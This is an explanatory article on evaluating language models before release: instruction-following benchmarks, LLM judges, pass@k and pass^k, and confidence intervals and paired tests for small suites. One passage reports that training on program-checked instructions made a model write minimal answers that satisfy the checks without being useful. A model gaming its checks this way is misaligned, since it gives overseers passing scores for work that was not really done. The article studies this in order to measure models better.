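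The remaining errors show why the test needs both measures. Trigger similarity was now 0.84, above the rough minimum that EvalScope gives for a later Kimi model. But schema accuracy was only 76%, partly because the model called tools that appeared earlier in the conversation but were not available in the current request. The official service has a component that prevents this, but vLLM did not have one at the time.

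Ordinary monitoring could have missed the whole problem. Both before and after the fixes, 3,997 of the 4,000 requests finished with a response.

An easy suite would have caught the fault. Suppose each of ten simple tasks needs one tool call, and a properly working deployment almost always passes. The original vLLM deployment would pass about two. Even the repaired one, at 78% of the official number, would pass all ten only about 8% of the time. But ten passes would be weak evidence of ability, since a much weaker model on working servers could pass them too. OpenRouter similarly chose the τ²-bench airline tasks for comparing providers of the same model because even weak models score well above zero on them.

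The timing of such a test also matters, because a team that switches on release day, as the shop wants to, does so at the worst time. OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto* reports that providers differ most just after a model's launch, while they are still adapting their software to its formats.

### Instructions that a program can verify

The shop's summary tasks have no tools or database, so a program can inspect only the text. IFEval, published in 2023, made this kind of test popular. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction, and each prompt contains one to three instructions that a short program can check. One prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well. Other types of instruction limit capital letters, require certain keywords, or ask for a list or JSON, a standard data format.

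Researchers report IFEval results in two ways that are easy to confuse. The prompt-level score is the share of replies that follow every instruction in their prompt, and the instruction-level score is the share of all instructions followed. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), for example, gives both. Each of the shop's ten summary tasks requires three bullets, at most 15 words per bullet and a date, which makes thirty instructions in total. If the model breaks one instruction in each of three summaries, it scores 70% at the prompt level and 90% at the instruction level. If it breaks all three in a single summary, it scores 90% on both. The prompt-level score is better for a release decision, because the shop can't send a summary with the wrong date even if the bullets are correct.

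Scoring can also be strict, which checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it, or loose, which also checks it after removing the first or last line and some formatting, such as asterisks. If a model writes "Here is your summary:" above three correct bullets, a check that allows only the bullets will fail the reply under strict scoring and pass it under loose scoring. Removing a line can also bring a reply under its word limit, so loose scoring passes some replies that should fail. If the shop publishes the summaries automatically, it needs the strict score. A much higher loose score would then suggest that a small change to the prompt could fix many of the failures.

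### Do models learn the test's instructions?

Strong models have little left to gain on IFEval. GPT-5 scored 95.9% in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Dong, Zhang and colleagues also wrote ten related versions of each prompt, for example by rephrasing it or changing a length requirement from 400 words to 450, and counted a success only if the model passed all ten. GPT-5's score fell by 18.3%, to about 78%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell by 54.7%.

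Passing all ten prompts is harder than passing one, so these drops don't prove that small changes in wording confuse the models. A model that failed each prompt at random 4.1% of the time would pass all ten only 66% of the time, and GPT-5 did better than that. The result does show that a score of 95.9% on single prompts doesn't mean near-perfect reliability.

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested for overfitting more directly. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new types of instruction, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it, even though models with only 2 billion parameters could score over 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types. The gap alone is weak evidence of overfitting, because they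 chose the new instructions to be difficult.

Their training experiments are more convincing, and show that part of what the models learned was specific to the test. Training a model on more of IFEval's instruction types raised its IFEval score but had much less effect on its IFBench score. Models trained on different numbers from those in the test (limits of 20 to 40 sentences, say, rather than 1 to 20) also scored consistently lower than models trained on the same numbers.

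Top scores on IFBench are also nearing the ceiling. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* lists Grok 4.3 at 83.3% and two other models at 82.9%, a gap of about one prompt. The new instruction types have been public since 2025, so these scores may also reflect overfitting.

Training on program-checked instructions can also make answers worse. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the practice set that accompanies IFBench. Its IFBench score rose from 27% to 43%, but its score on a benchmark with broader, expert-written criteria fell from 39% to 37%. The typical answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 during training, and some answers contained little more than the required words. The shop's check has the same weakness, since a model could pass it with three one-line bullets, one giving the right date and two containing nothing useful.

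LIFT-Bench, which Goldstein and colleagues released in October 2026, addresses this by also testing content. A model must write a document on a given topic, and a language model judges whether the document covers the required points. In most tasks, each instruction applies to one section. GPT-5.5 met 96% of the requirements in these tasks on average, and Kimi K3 met 95%. In tasks where every instruction applied to the whole document, the averages fell to 71% for GPT-5.5 and 84% for Kimi K3.

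The lower scores may partly reflect badly matched instructions, because nothing in the process checks all of a task's instructions for conflicts. One published example asks for a section in German that uses the English word "tournament" at least three times. A model can do both, but one that writes natural German would probably fail.

### Using a model as the judge

A language model can try to judge whether a summary is fair, which the shop's program cannot do. The harness gives this judge the notice, the summary and a criterion, such as "mentions the exception for furniture", and the judge returns a verdict. Anthropic still recommends using programs wherever they work, partly because a judge's verdicts need to be checked against people's.

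Goldstein and colleagues published such a check. People labelled 305 pairs of a requirement and a response, and found that 227 responses met the requirement and 78 did not. Several judges then assessed the same pairs.

| Judge | Text it received | Bad responses caught, of 78 | Good responses rejected, of 227 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | The whole document | 10 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Only the relevant part | 33 | 6 |
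| Qwen3-32B | Only the relevant part | 48 | 72 |

Given only the relevant part, Gemma agreed with people on 83% of the pairs, while a judge that accepted everything would have agreed on 74%. Gemma missed 45 of the 78 bad responses. LIFT-Bench uses this judge, so its content scores are probably too high. Qwen3-32B caught more of the bad responses but rejected almost a third of the good ones. A team should therefore report how often a judge accepts bad responses and how often it rejects good ones, instead of a single agreement rate.

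Giving the judge less to read made the largest difference, while changes to the grading instructions hardly helped. Anthropic also suggests using a separate judge for each quality, with a clear description of what counts as a pass, and letting each judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. A person can then review those cases.

Several judges can also vote on each attempt. In RideWay, three models from different developers each judge an attempt three times, and at least two of the three models must pass it. Han and colleagues left these models out of the comparison because judges may favour models from their own family. Even with randomness set to zero, repeated verdicts differed on 2–3% of attempts. Voting reduces the effect of this variation, but it doesn't correct the result when all three judges are too lenient.

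The shop could validate a judge in a day. It might take 30 good summaries from the pilot and 30 with a planted fault, such as a missing exception or a claim that isn't in the notice. Two colleagues would mark all 60 separately, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Where they disagree, the criterion is probably too vague, and they should rewrite it before concluding that the judge is at fault. The shop can then count how many bad summaries the judge accepts and how many good ones it rejects, and later use those error rates to correct the pass rate. Planted faults tend to be more obvious than natural ones, so the shop should add real failures as it finds them. It should also repeat the exercise whenever it changes the judge's model or prompt, because either change can shift the pass rate even if the quality of the summaries stays the same.

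## Combining checks and repeated attempts into one score

Suppose the shop adds two judged criteria to its summary task. The summary must mention the exception for furniture, and it must not include any claim that isn't in the notice. The task already checks the bullet count, the word limit and the date, so it now has five checks, and the harness has to combine five results into one. If it runs the task several times, it also has to combine the attempts. The way it combines them can change the score by tens of points, even if the model stays the same.

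### When every check must pass

If a model passes each of m independent checks with probability p, it passes all of them with probability p^m. Five checks at 97% give 0.97⁵, or 86%.

Real checks are rarely independent. Suppose a model passes each of five checks on 97% of attempts. If its only failures are empty replies, every check fails on the same attempts and the combined pass rate is also 97%. If no two checks ever fail together, the combined pass rate is 85%.

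Requiring all five checks makes an easy task harder because the model has more chances to slip, even though no single check demands more understanding than before. A team could push an easy task into the 30–70% band by adding trivial requirements, since a model that passes each of twenty checks 97% of the time would pass all of them 54% of the time. The task would then measure how carefully a model follows a long list of rules, which is useful to know for the shop's summaries but is little help in predicting which model can fix a harder bug.

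Faults in the checks add up in the same way. If each of five checks wrongly rejects 1% of good answers, a perfect model will fail about 5% of the time. To show the range of possible checks, Anthropic describes a task to fix a login that accepts an empty password. The task is graded with unit tests, a model's judgement of the code's quality, programs that inspect the code without running it, a search of the security log and a list of required tool calls. Anthropic says that in practice coding tests usually need only the unit tests and the model's judgement, and that teams should add the other checks when they have a reason to.

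### What partial credit recovers

Anthropic names two alternatives to requiring every check. In weighted scoring, the combined result must reach a threshold. Hybrid scoring mixes the two approaches.

For the kettle return, the shop might weight the correct database at 50%, the identity check at 20%, the right refund amount in the reply at 20%, and a conversation of at most ten turns at 10%. With a threshold of 80%, an agent that never verifies the customer's identity could still pass. A hybrid rule avoids this by making the database and the identity check compulsory and giving partial credit only for the rest.

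The team can also drop the threshold and record the share of checks passed. The benefit depends on how strong the model is, as the information formula from the section on easy tasks shows. The table assumes five independent checks, each with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.

| Ability | Passes each check | Passes all five | Information in the five separate results | Information in the single verdict |
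|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 50% | 3% | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 53% | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 98% | 91% | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Partial credit helps with the floor effect but not the ceiling effect. A weak model almost never passes all five checks but often passes one or two, so partial credit recovers nearly all the information about it. When a strong model fails, it usually fails exactly one check, so partial credit recovers almost no information beyond the pass/fail result.

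It also gives credit to some attempts that deserve none. For example, an agent that ignores the customer would get the 10% for a short conversation. Whatever the scoring rule, the harness should save the result of every check, because "failed the date check" is much more useful than "failed" to the person fixing the prompt.

### The argument over sudden jumps

Researchers disagree about whether all-or-nothing scoring makes language models' improvement look sudden. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which seemed to be absent in small models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had produced many of these jumps.

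Their argument uses the same arithmetic as the five checks. An addition problem with a five-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. Suppose successive models get each digit right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, independently of the other digits. They get 0.001%, 0.2%, 3%, 17% and 59% of whole answers right. Accuracy per digit rises by 20 points at each step, but the score rises by only about 0.2 points at the first step and by 42 points at the last.

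Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 models by how many pieces of text would have to change to make each answer correct, and the improvement then looked gradual. On much larger test sets, small models that had seemed to score zero got a few answers right. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the reported jumps occurred under two scoring rules, one for exact matches and one for multiple choice.

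Wei answered in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that an exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 has no use for 37. This is a fair defence of strict scoring, but it doesn't refute Schaeffer's explanation of the jumps.

Du and colleagues challenged this explanation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They compared models by their error in predicting text during training, instead of by size. On several benchmarks, including MMLU, scores stayed at the level of guessing until this error fell below a certain point, and then rose. The pattern remained when they scored multiple-choice questions by the probability the model gave the correct answer, instead of as right or wrong. Strict scoring can create jumps in scores, but it probably does not account for all of them.

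The shop may see the same effect on a smaller scale. If a new version raises the pass rate on five-check summaries from 59% to 86%, it might look like a different class of model. Improving from 90% to 97% on each check would be enough to produce that result, and the shop could tell from the saved check results whether this happened.

### Two ways to score repeated attempts

A model can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. Two measures describe what happens over k attempts. pass@k is the probability that at least one of them passes, and pass^k is the probability that all of them pass. If a model passes each attempt at a task with probability p, independently, then

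pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

In Anthropic's example, an agent succeeds on 75% of attempts. Its chance of succeeding on all three of three attempts (pass^3) is 42%, and its chance of succeeding at least once (pass@3) is 98%. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that customers expect to work every time.

pass@k is only meaningful if somebody can recognize the successful attempt. A programmer who asks for three fixes to the instalment bug can run the tests and keep one that works. A customer can't choose among three refunds, so a high pass@3 on the tool-use tasks would be little comfort to the shop.

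The team doesn't know p in advance, so it runs each task n times and counts the passes, c. Substituting c/n for p in the formulas above gives biased results. Suppose a model passes a task half the time, so its true pass^2 is 25%. After two attempts, c/n is 0, ½ or 1 with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, so the average of its square is 37.5%, which is far too high.

The usual estimators avoid the bias by counting groups of attempts. Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Of these groups, C(n − c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only passes, so

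estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

OpenAI published the pass@k estimator with HumanEval in 2021, and the pass^k estimator comes from τ-bench. Suppose the new version passes the kettle task in seven of ten attempts, and the shop wants estimates for groups of three. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts from ten. Only one of these groups consists of the three failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 1/120, or 0.992. All three attempts passed in 35 of the groups, so the estimate of pass^3 is 35/120, or 0.292.

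The team should calculate the estimate for each task and then average the results. Raising the average pass rate to the power k gives the wrong answer whenever some tasks are harder than others, and the error can be large.

### Spreading out the strong models

pass^k widens the gap between strong models. If one model passes 99% of attempts on every task and another passes 95%, their pass^10 values are 90% and 60%, so a gap of four points becomes one of 30. pass@k widens the gap between weak models, and rates of 1% and 5% become 10% and 40% over ten attempts. Near the ceiling, pass@k narrows the gap.

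The price is ten times as many attempts, or about $370 for the shop's suite.

The wider gap also makes the difference between the models look more certain than it is, because pass^k rescales the information in the attempts without adding any. With ten attempts at each of thirty tasks, the better model would pass 297 of 300 attempts on average and the other 285. This gap of 12 is about 2.9 times the typical variation due to chance. If only tasks passed on all ten attempts count, the averages are 27.1 and 18.0 tasks, and that gap is also about 2.9 times its typical chance variation.

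Running more attempts does add information. With one attempt per task, the expected gap would be 1.2 passes, slightly smaller than its typical chance variation. The gain comes from the 270 extra attempts, and the team would have it even if it reported nothing but the plain pass rate. (Ten attempts at one task still teach less about the shop's work in general than one attempt at each of ten tasks.)

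### Equal pass rates with different failures

Repeated runs also show whether failures recur on the same tasks, which a single run cannot show. Suppose two models each pass 95% of attempts on a 20-task suite. The first always fails the gift-card refund task and always passes the other nineteen, while the second has a 5% chance of failing each task. In a single run, both would typically pass about nineteen tasks.

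Over ten attempts, the patchy model has a pass^10 and a pass@10 of 95%. The erratic model has a pass^10 of 60% and a pass@10 of almost 100%. Retrying a failed task doesn't help the patchy model, but the erratic model nearly always succeeds on the second attempt.

The two models need different fixes. For the patchy model, the shop should read the failed attempts and correct the task if its check is faulty. If the check is sound, the shop should send gift-card refunds to a clerk until it has a fix. For the erratic model, the shop could add a step that verifies the refund before it goes through and tries again if something is wrong.

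If requests resemble the suite, both models fail one customer in twenty, so the patchy model's higher pass^10 does not make it better for customers. Its failures are easier to plan for once the shop knows about them, but until then every customer with a gift card gets the wrong refund. A team that reports pass^k should also report the plain pass rate.

Results from RideWay, the ride-booking benchmark, include a similar pair. Han and colleagues gave 24 models three attempts at each of 58 tasks.

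| Model | Attempts passed | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo v2.5 Pro (highest pass rate) | 87.4% | 96.6% | 77.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.5% | 75.9% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 60.3% | 82.8% | 32.8% |

Kimi and Gemma passed almost the same share of attempts, but Gemma was less consistent. Kimi passed 27 of the 58 tasks every time and 44 at least once, while Gemma passed 19 every time and 48 at least once. Gemma's failures still tended to fall on particular tasks. If all 58 had been equally hard for it, it would have passed about 94% of them at least once and 22% every time, rather than 83% and 33%.

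Errors in the judging may explain part of the difference. A person regraded 75 attempts without seeing the verdicts of RideWay's three model judges, and agreed with the judges on 68. All seven disagreements involved attempts by the weaker half of the models, which includes Gemma but not Kimi, and in five of them the judges had rejected a success. If a judge wrongly failed one attempt in ten, an agent that always succeeded would have a pass^3 of 73%, because a single wrong rejection fails the whole run of three. Some of the gap may also be luck, since each task had only three attempts.

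Han and colleagues also sorted the models by pass rate into four groups of six and subtracted pass^3 from pass@3. The difference was 23 points in the top group, 33 and 39 in the middle groups and 21 in the bottom group. Arithmetic alone favours larger differences in the middle groups. If every task had the same pass rate p, the difference would be 3p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. In all four groups, the observed difference was about half to three-fifths of what this formula gives for the models' pass rates, so by that standard the groups are about equally consistent.

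None of the 24 models used hidden reasoning, because Han and colleagues could not compare it fairly with visible steps. The same companies' reasoning models may therefore be more consistent than the models tested.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark from Google (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), applies the strict measure to questions that people find easy. The paper tests 18 models on 544 questions in 136 families of four. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign. The answer is a list of five colours, so one misread letter makes the whole answer wrong.

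Each family has one seed question and three variants. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variants change the seed's wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, for a total of sixteen correct answers.

Asking several versions of a question, and repeating each one, helps to explain a failure. If a model always answers three versions correctly and always fails the fourth, it has trouble with something specific to that version, whereas occasional misses on all four are random slips. Repeating a single version cannot reveal the first problem, and asking each version only once cannot distinguish it from random slips.

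The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the strict sixteen-answer measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% on the looser version, which requires only one success in four attempts. Lower-ranked models differ widely on the strict measure. Faisal reports 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the weakest model.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that high scores on a single try hide substantial unreliability. Part of the drop from single-try scores to whole-family scores is arithmetic, as with the ten versions of each IFEval prompt, because one mistake fails the whole family. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. It completed 92.4% of families without a mistake, but would have completed only about 70% if its errors had fallen at random. Its errors are therefore concentrated in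 a small share of the families, so it is closer to the patchy model than to the erratic one.

Errors are also concentrated by type, with mistakes in visual perception accounting for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that misjudged positions, directions or paths make up 31% and miscounted objects 23%. More reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. The shop's tasks contain no images, so the overall score is a poor guide to how reliably a model would handle the shop's returns.

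The choice of questions also affects what the scores mean. Kelly and colleagues tried each candidate seed four times on five models: two versions of Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They kept a seed only if at least one of the twenty answers was wrong and a reviewer judged the seed simple, easy for people without special knowledge, and absurd for a leading model to fail.

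The exam leaves out seeds that all five models answered correctly every time, so Astra would probably score higher than 97.8% on an ordinary mix of easy questions.

The filter is much less strict than the one behind Aider's benchmark, which kept exercises that most of its reference models had failed. If all five models answer a seed correctly 95% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty answers will be wrong. At 99%, the chance is still 18%. The filter therefore keeps many questions that the older models usually got right. Some bias remains against those five models, and perhaps against their successors if they share the same weaknesses.

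Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed in the final set correctly, but that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models score higher on a single attempt. The 85.8% is not evidence that these models are less reliable than people, because the raters' figure covers one answer per question, not sixteen per family.

The shop can use the idea of families with little extra work. It can send the kettle message once, then three versions with different products, order numbers and phrasing, instead of sending the same message four times. If the model fails one version, a few more attempts at that version will show whether the failure was a one-off.

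The $50 budget leaves room to repeat only the cheaper tasks. One full run costs about $37. Two more attempts at each of the ten tool-use tasks would add about $9, and two more at each summary would add less than a dollar. The shop would then have three attempts at twenty of its thirty tasks for about $47. A second attempt at all ten coding tasks would cost another $33, so the shop can run those only once.

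## What a few dozen results prove, and how to set the release rule

If the new version passes all thirty of the shop's tasks, with one attempt at each, its true failure rate is probably still above zero. A version that fails one task in fifty would pass all thirty 55% of the time, and a version that fails one in ten would do so 4% of the time.

The true pass rate is the share of tasks the version would pass if it were given an unlimited supply of tasks like these thirty. A 95% confidence interval is a range for that share, calculated by a method whose ranges should contain the true value 95% of the time. The interval accounts only for chance, so if the thirty tasks are easier than customers' tasks, it will be too optimistic however the team calculates it.

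### Intervals for a small suite

The usual textbook interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / N)

where p is the observed pass rate and N is the number of results. With thirty passes, p is 1, the square root is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. With 27 passes it runs from 79.3% to 100.7%, which is impossible.

The formula goes wrong because it works out the spread of results from the observed pass rate, when the spread depends on the true one. If the true rate were 95%, the scores of thirty-task runs would typically vary by about 4 points, whatever one particular run happened to show. A method that Edwin Wilson published in 1927 corrects this. It keeps every true rate θ that lies within z standard errors of the observed rate, and it calculates the standard error from θ itself. (For a 95% interval, z is 1.96.) The ends of the interval are the two solutions of

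(p − θ)² = z² θ(1 − θ) / N

which are

θ = [p + z²/2N ± z √(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N)

For a perfect score, the upper end is 100% and the lower end simplifies to N / (N + z²). With thirty passes, the lower end is 30/33.84, or 88.6%.

A Bayesian calculation gives nearly the same answer. It starts by treating every pass rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After S passes in N attempts, the plausibility of each rate follows a curve called the Beta distribution:

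θ ~ Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S)

The middle 95% of this curve is the interval. The curve also gives the probability that the true pass rate is below 90%. After thirty straight passes, that probability is 0.9³¹, or 3.8%, though it depends on the starting assumption.

| Passes out of 30 | Textbook interval | Wilson interval | Beta interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% | 88.8% to 99.9% |
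| 29 | 90.2% to 103.1% | 83.3% to 99.4% | 83.3% to 99.2% |
| 28 | 84.4% to 102.3% | 78.7% to 98.2% | 78.6% to 98.0% |
| 27 | 79.3% to 100.7% | 74.4% to 96.5% | 74.2% to 96.4% |

### The rule of three

Before a release, the team mostly wants to know how bad the new version could be, so it needs only one end of the interval. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest f that keeps this chance at 5% or more is

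f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For thirty passes, f is 9.5%. On 10,000 customer returns like those in the suite, the result can't exclude about 950 mistakes.

A handy approximation is 3/n, which gives 10% for thirty passes. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Drug companies use this rule of three when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, uses 3/n as the upper limit and warns that seeing no cases doesn't mean a drug carries no risk.

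The team can also solve the formula for the number of passes it needs. The costs are based on the shop's average of $1.23 per attempt.

| Failure rate to rule out | Passes needed without a failure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $36 |
| 5% | 59 | $73 |
| 2% | 149 | $184 |
| 1% | 299 | $369 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $3,694 |

The numbers are for different tasks, so somebody has to write 299 of them, which will cost far more than running them. Allowing one failure raises the number of tasks needed to rule out a 1% failure rate from 299 to 473.

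### How often the intervals are right

Researchers can test a method of calculating intervals by simulation, where they know the true pass rate. They generate many sets of results, calculate an interval from each, and find the share of intervals that contain the true rate. This share is called coverage, and for a 95% interval it should be 95%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew 100 true pass rates at random and simulated 200 sets of results for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the textbook interval for large samples. Even with 100 results, that interval contained the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Beta intervals came close to their targets at every size. The Beta interval had a slight advantage because the simulation drew pass rates evenly from 0% to 100%, as that method assumes.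 In tests with other distributions, it still generally did no worse than the textbook interval.

Many people recommend the bootstrap for small samples. It draws new sets of thirty from the thirty observed results, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the pass rate varies between them. If all thirty results are passes, every new set is too, and the interval again has zero width. Arawjo (2026) covers the bootstrap in a larger study, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. He simulated pass/fail results at twelve true pass rates. He also drew small samples from real benchmark results, treating the score on the full benchmark as the truth.

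| Number of results | Bootstrap, simulated | Wilson, simulated | Bootstrap, real results | Wilson, real results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.4% | 95.6% | 85.5% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 79.7% | 95.9% | 90.9% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.8% | 95.2% | 93.6% | 95.8% |
| 100 | 91.4% | 94.6% | 95.3% | 96.2% |

The bootstrap did worse in the simulations because seven of the twelve pass rates were within 10 points of 0% or 100%. A model with a true pass rate of 98% passes all 15 tasks 74% of the time, and whenever it does, the bootstrap interval misses the true rate. This happens less often on real benchmarks, where many scores are mid-range. But a release suite usually tests a strong model on tasks it should pass, so the simulated figures are probably the better guide for the shop.

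Bowyer and colleagues accept that the textbook interval is usually good enough when its assumptions hold, as with thousands of unrelated questions. They don't give a minimum sample size for it, because that depends on the pass rate and on how the questions are related. The Wilson interval is just as easy to calculate, so a small team has little reason to use anything else.

### Fewer than 15 results, and results from a judge

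Arawjo built his recommendations into evalstats, a free Python package that chooses a suitable method for the data. It reports no statistics for fewer than 15 results. This cut-off is partly a judgement call. In his simulations, limiting false alarms without missing real differences became hardest at around 15 results, but he also recommends the Wilson interval for samples as small as ten.

The cut-off matters to the shop because each of its three groups has only ten tasks. If the new version passes all ten tool-use tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. The team should report such a result as "10 of 10" rather than as a pass rate of 100%, because ten attempts are too few to establish the rate that precisely.

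The minimum of 15 also applies to human labels when a language model judges the results. A judge's errors don't average out as the number of summaries grows, so a narrow interval around its pass rate can be narrow in the wrong place. evalstats corrects for this with prediction-powered inference, which uses a random sample of human verdicts to measure the judge's bias. In its simplest form,

corrected rate = judge's rate on everything + (people's rate − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

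Say the shop has collected 300 summaries and the judge passes 90% of them. Two colleagues label a random sample of 30 and pass 24, while the judge passes 27 of the same 30. The judge's pass rate is 10 points too high on this sample, so the corrected pass rate for all 300 is 80%. The full method also gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they predict human verdicts poorly.

The correction doesn't turn 300 verdicts into 300 labels. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, the labels are worth about

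labels / (1 − ρ²(1 − labels/total))

With ρ² at 0.4, which Arawjo suggests as a minimum, the shop's 30 labels would be as informative as about 47. The 60 summaries with planted faults from the earlier validation can't serve as the labelled sample, because they aren't a random selection of what the model writes. The team also must not adjust the judge's prompt to fit the labelled summaries, or the correction will underestimate the judge's errors.

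A judge that agrees closely with people can still need the correction. Arawjo constructed an example in which a new prompt improved a model's feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also made it shorter, and the judge gave longer answers higher scores. The judge's agreement with people was 0.83, where 1 is perfect, yet its raw scores showed a change of −0.08. With 15 human labels for each prompt, the corrected estimate was +1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

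For the ten summaries in the 30-task suite, all of this is unnecessary. Somebody can read them in a few minutes.

### Comparing two versions task by task

To find out whether the new version is worse than the old one, the team should run both on the same thirty tasks and compare the results task by task. McNemar's test (1947) uses only the tasks on which the versions differ, because tasks that both pass or both fail give no evidence about which is better. A task counts as a loss if only the old version passes it and as a gain if only the new one does.

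If the two versions are equally good, each task on which they differ is as likely to be a loss as a gain. The probability of six losses and no gains is then (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. The p-value is the probability that equally good versions would produce a split at least this lopsided in either direction, so it also includes six gains and no losses, which doubles the figure to 0.03. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Five losses and no gains give 0.06, slightly above that threshold.

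A team that only wants to detect a decline can skip the doubling if it decides to before seeing the results.

| Gains | Losses needed for p < 0.05, testing for any change | Losses needed, testing only for a decline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 |

In the first section's example, the new version lost two routine tasks and gained three hard ones. That split is not statistically significant under McNemar's test. The test only measures whether the new version is worse overall, so the team can't use it to determine whether those two routine tasks are really broken.

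The exact test is cautious with small samples. In Arawjo's simulations of equally good versions, it gave false alarms in only 1% of cases, although 5% were permitted. He recommends a variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gave false alarms in 1.9% of cases and detected 33% of the real differences, compared with 28% for the exact test. Under mid-p, five losses and no gains give a p-value of 0.03.

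He recommends Bonett and Price's interval for the size of the difference. It adds one imaginary loss and one imaginary gain before applying the textbook formula for paired results, so its width is never zero. If both versions pass all thirty tasks, the interval for the difference between their pass rates runs from −8.7 to +8.7 points. With six losses and no gains, the interval for the decline runs from 3 to 35 points.

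A small change in the total can hide many changes to individual tasks. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) ran successive versions of two open models ten times on each of 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Llama 3.1 scored only 1.6 points higher than Llama 3. But among the questions that the models neither always passed nor always failed, Llama 3.1 did reliably better on 34% and reliably worse on 28%.

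Single attempts missed 42% of the reliable changes and wrongly flagged 25% of the questions that hadn't changed. So when the shop reruns a lost task, it should run it several times on each version.

### Small drops need large samples

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. For two versions with pass rates p₁ and p₂, tested on separate sets of tasks, the number of tasks that each version needs for 80% power is roughly

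N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power to 80%. For pass rates of 97% and 99%, the brackets contain 0.0291 + 0.0099, or 0.039, and the squared gap is 0.0004, so detecting the difference takes about 765 tasks per version. Because the gap is squared, halving it requires about four times as many tasks.

Running both versions on the same tasks (a paired test) helps, because a hard task tends to lower both scores and affects their difference less. In the best case, where the better version passes every task the other passes, 385 tasks are enough to separate 97% from 99%. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that, across 40 comparisons between open models, an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one.

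Even large benchmarks can have too few questions to separate closely ranked models. On an MMLU-Pro leaderboard with 12,032 questions, Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten were too small to detect with 80% power.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, uses the paired test to compare models with cheaper versions that store some numbers less precisely. One such change to Llama 3.3 70B lowered its score by 0.3 points on 20,282 questions. The results of about 850 questions changed, with roughly 60 more going from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and the test for a decline gave a p-value of 0.025. If the researchers had treated the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference would have been about 0.49 points instead of 0.14, and the drop would have looked like noise.

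That detection is less certain than its p-value of 0.025 suggests, because the paper reports three tests on each of more than a dozen altered models. A 0.8-point drop in a smaller Llama model, with a p-value of 0.00002, is much more convincing.

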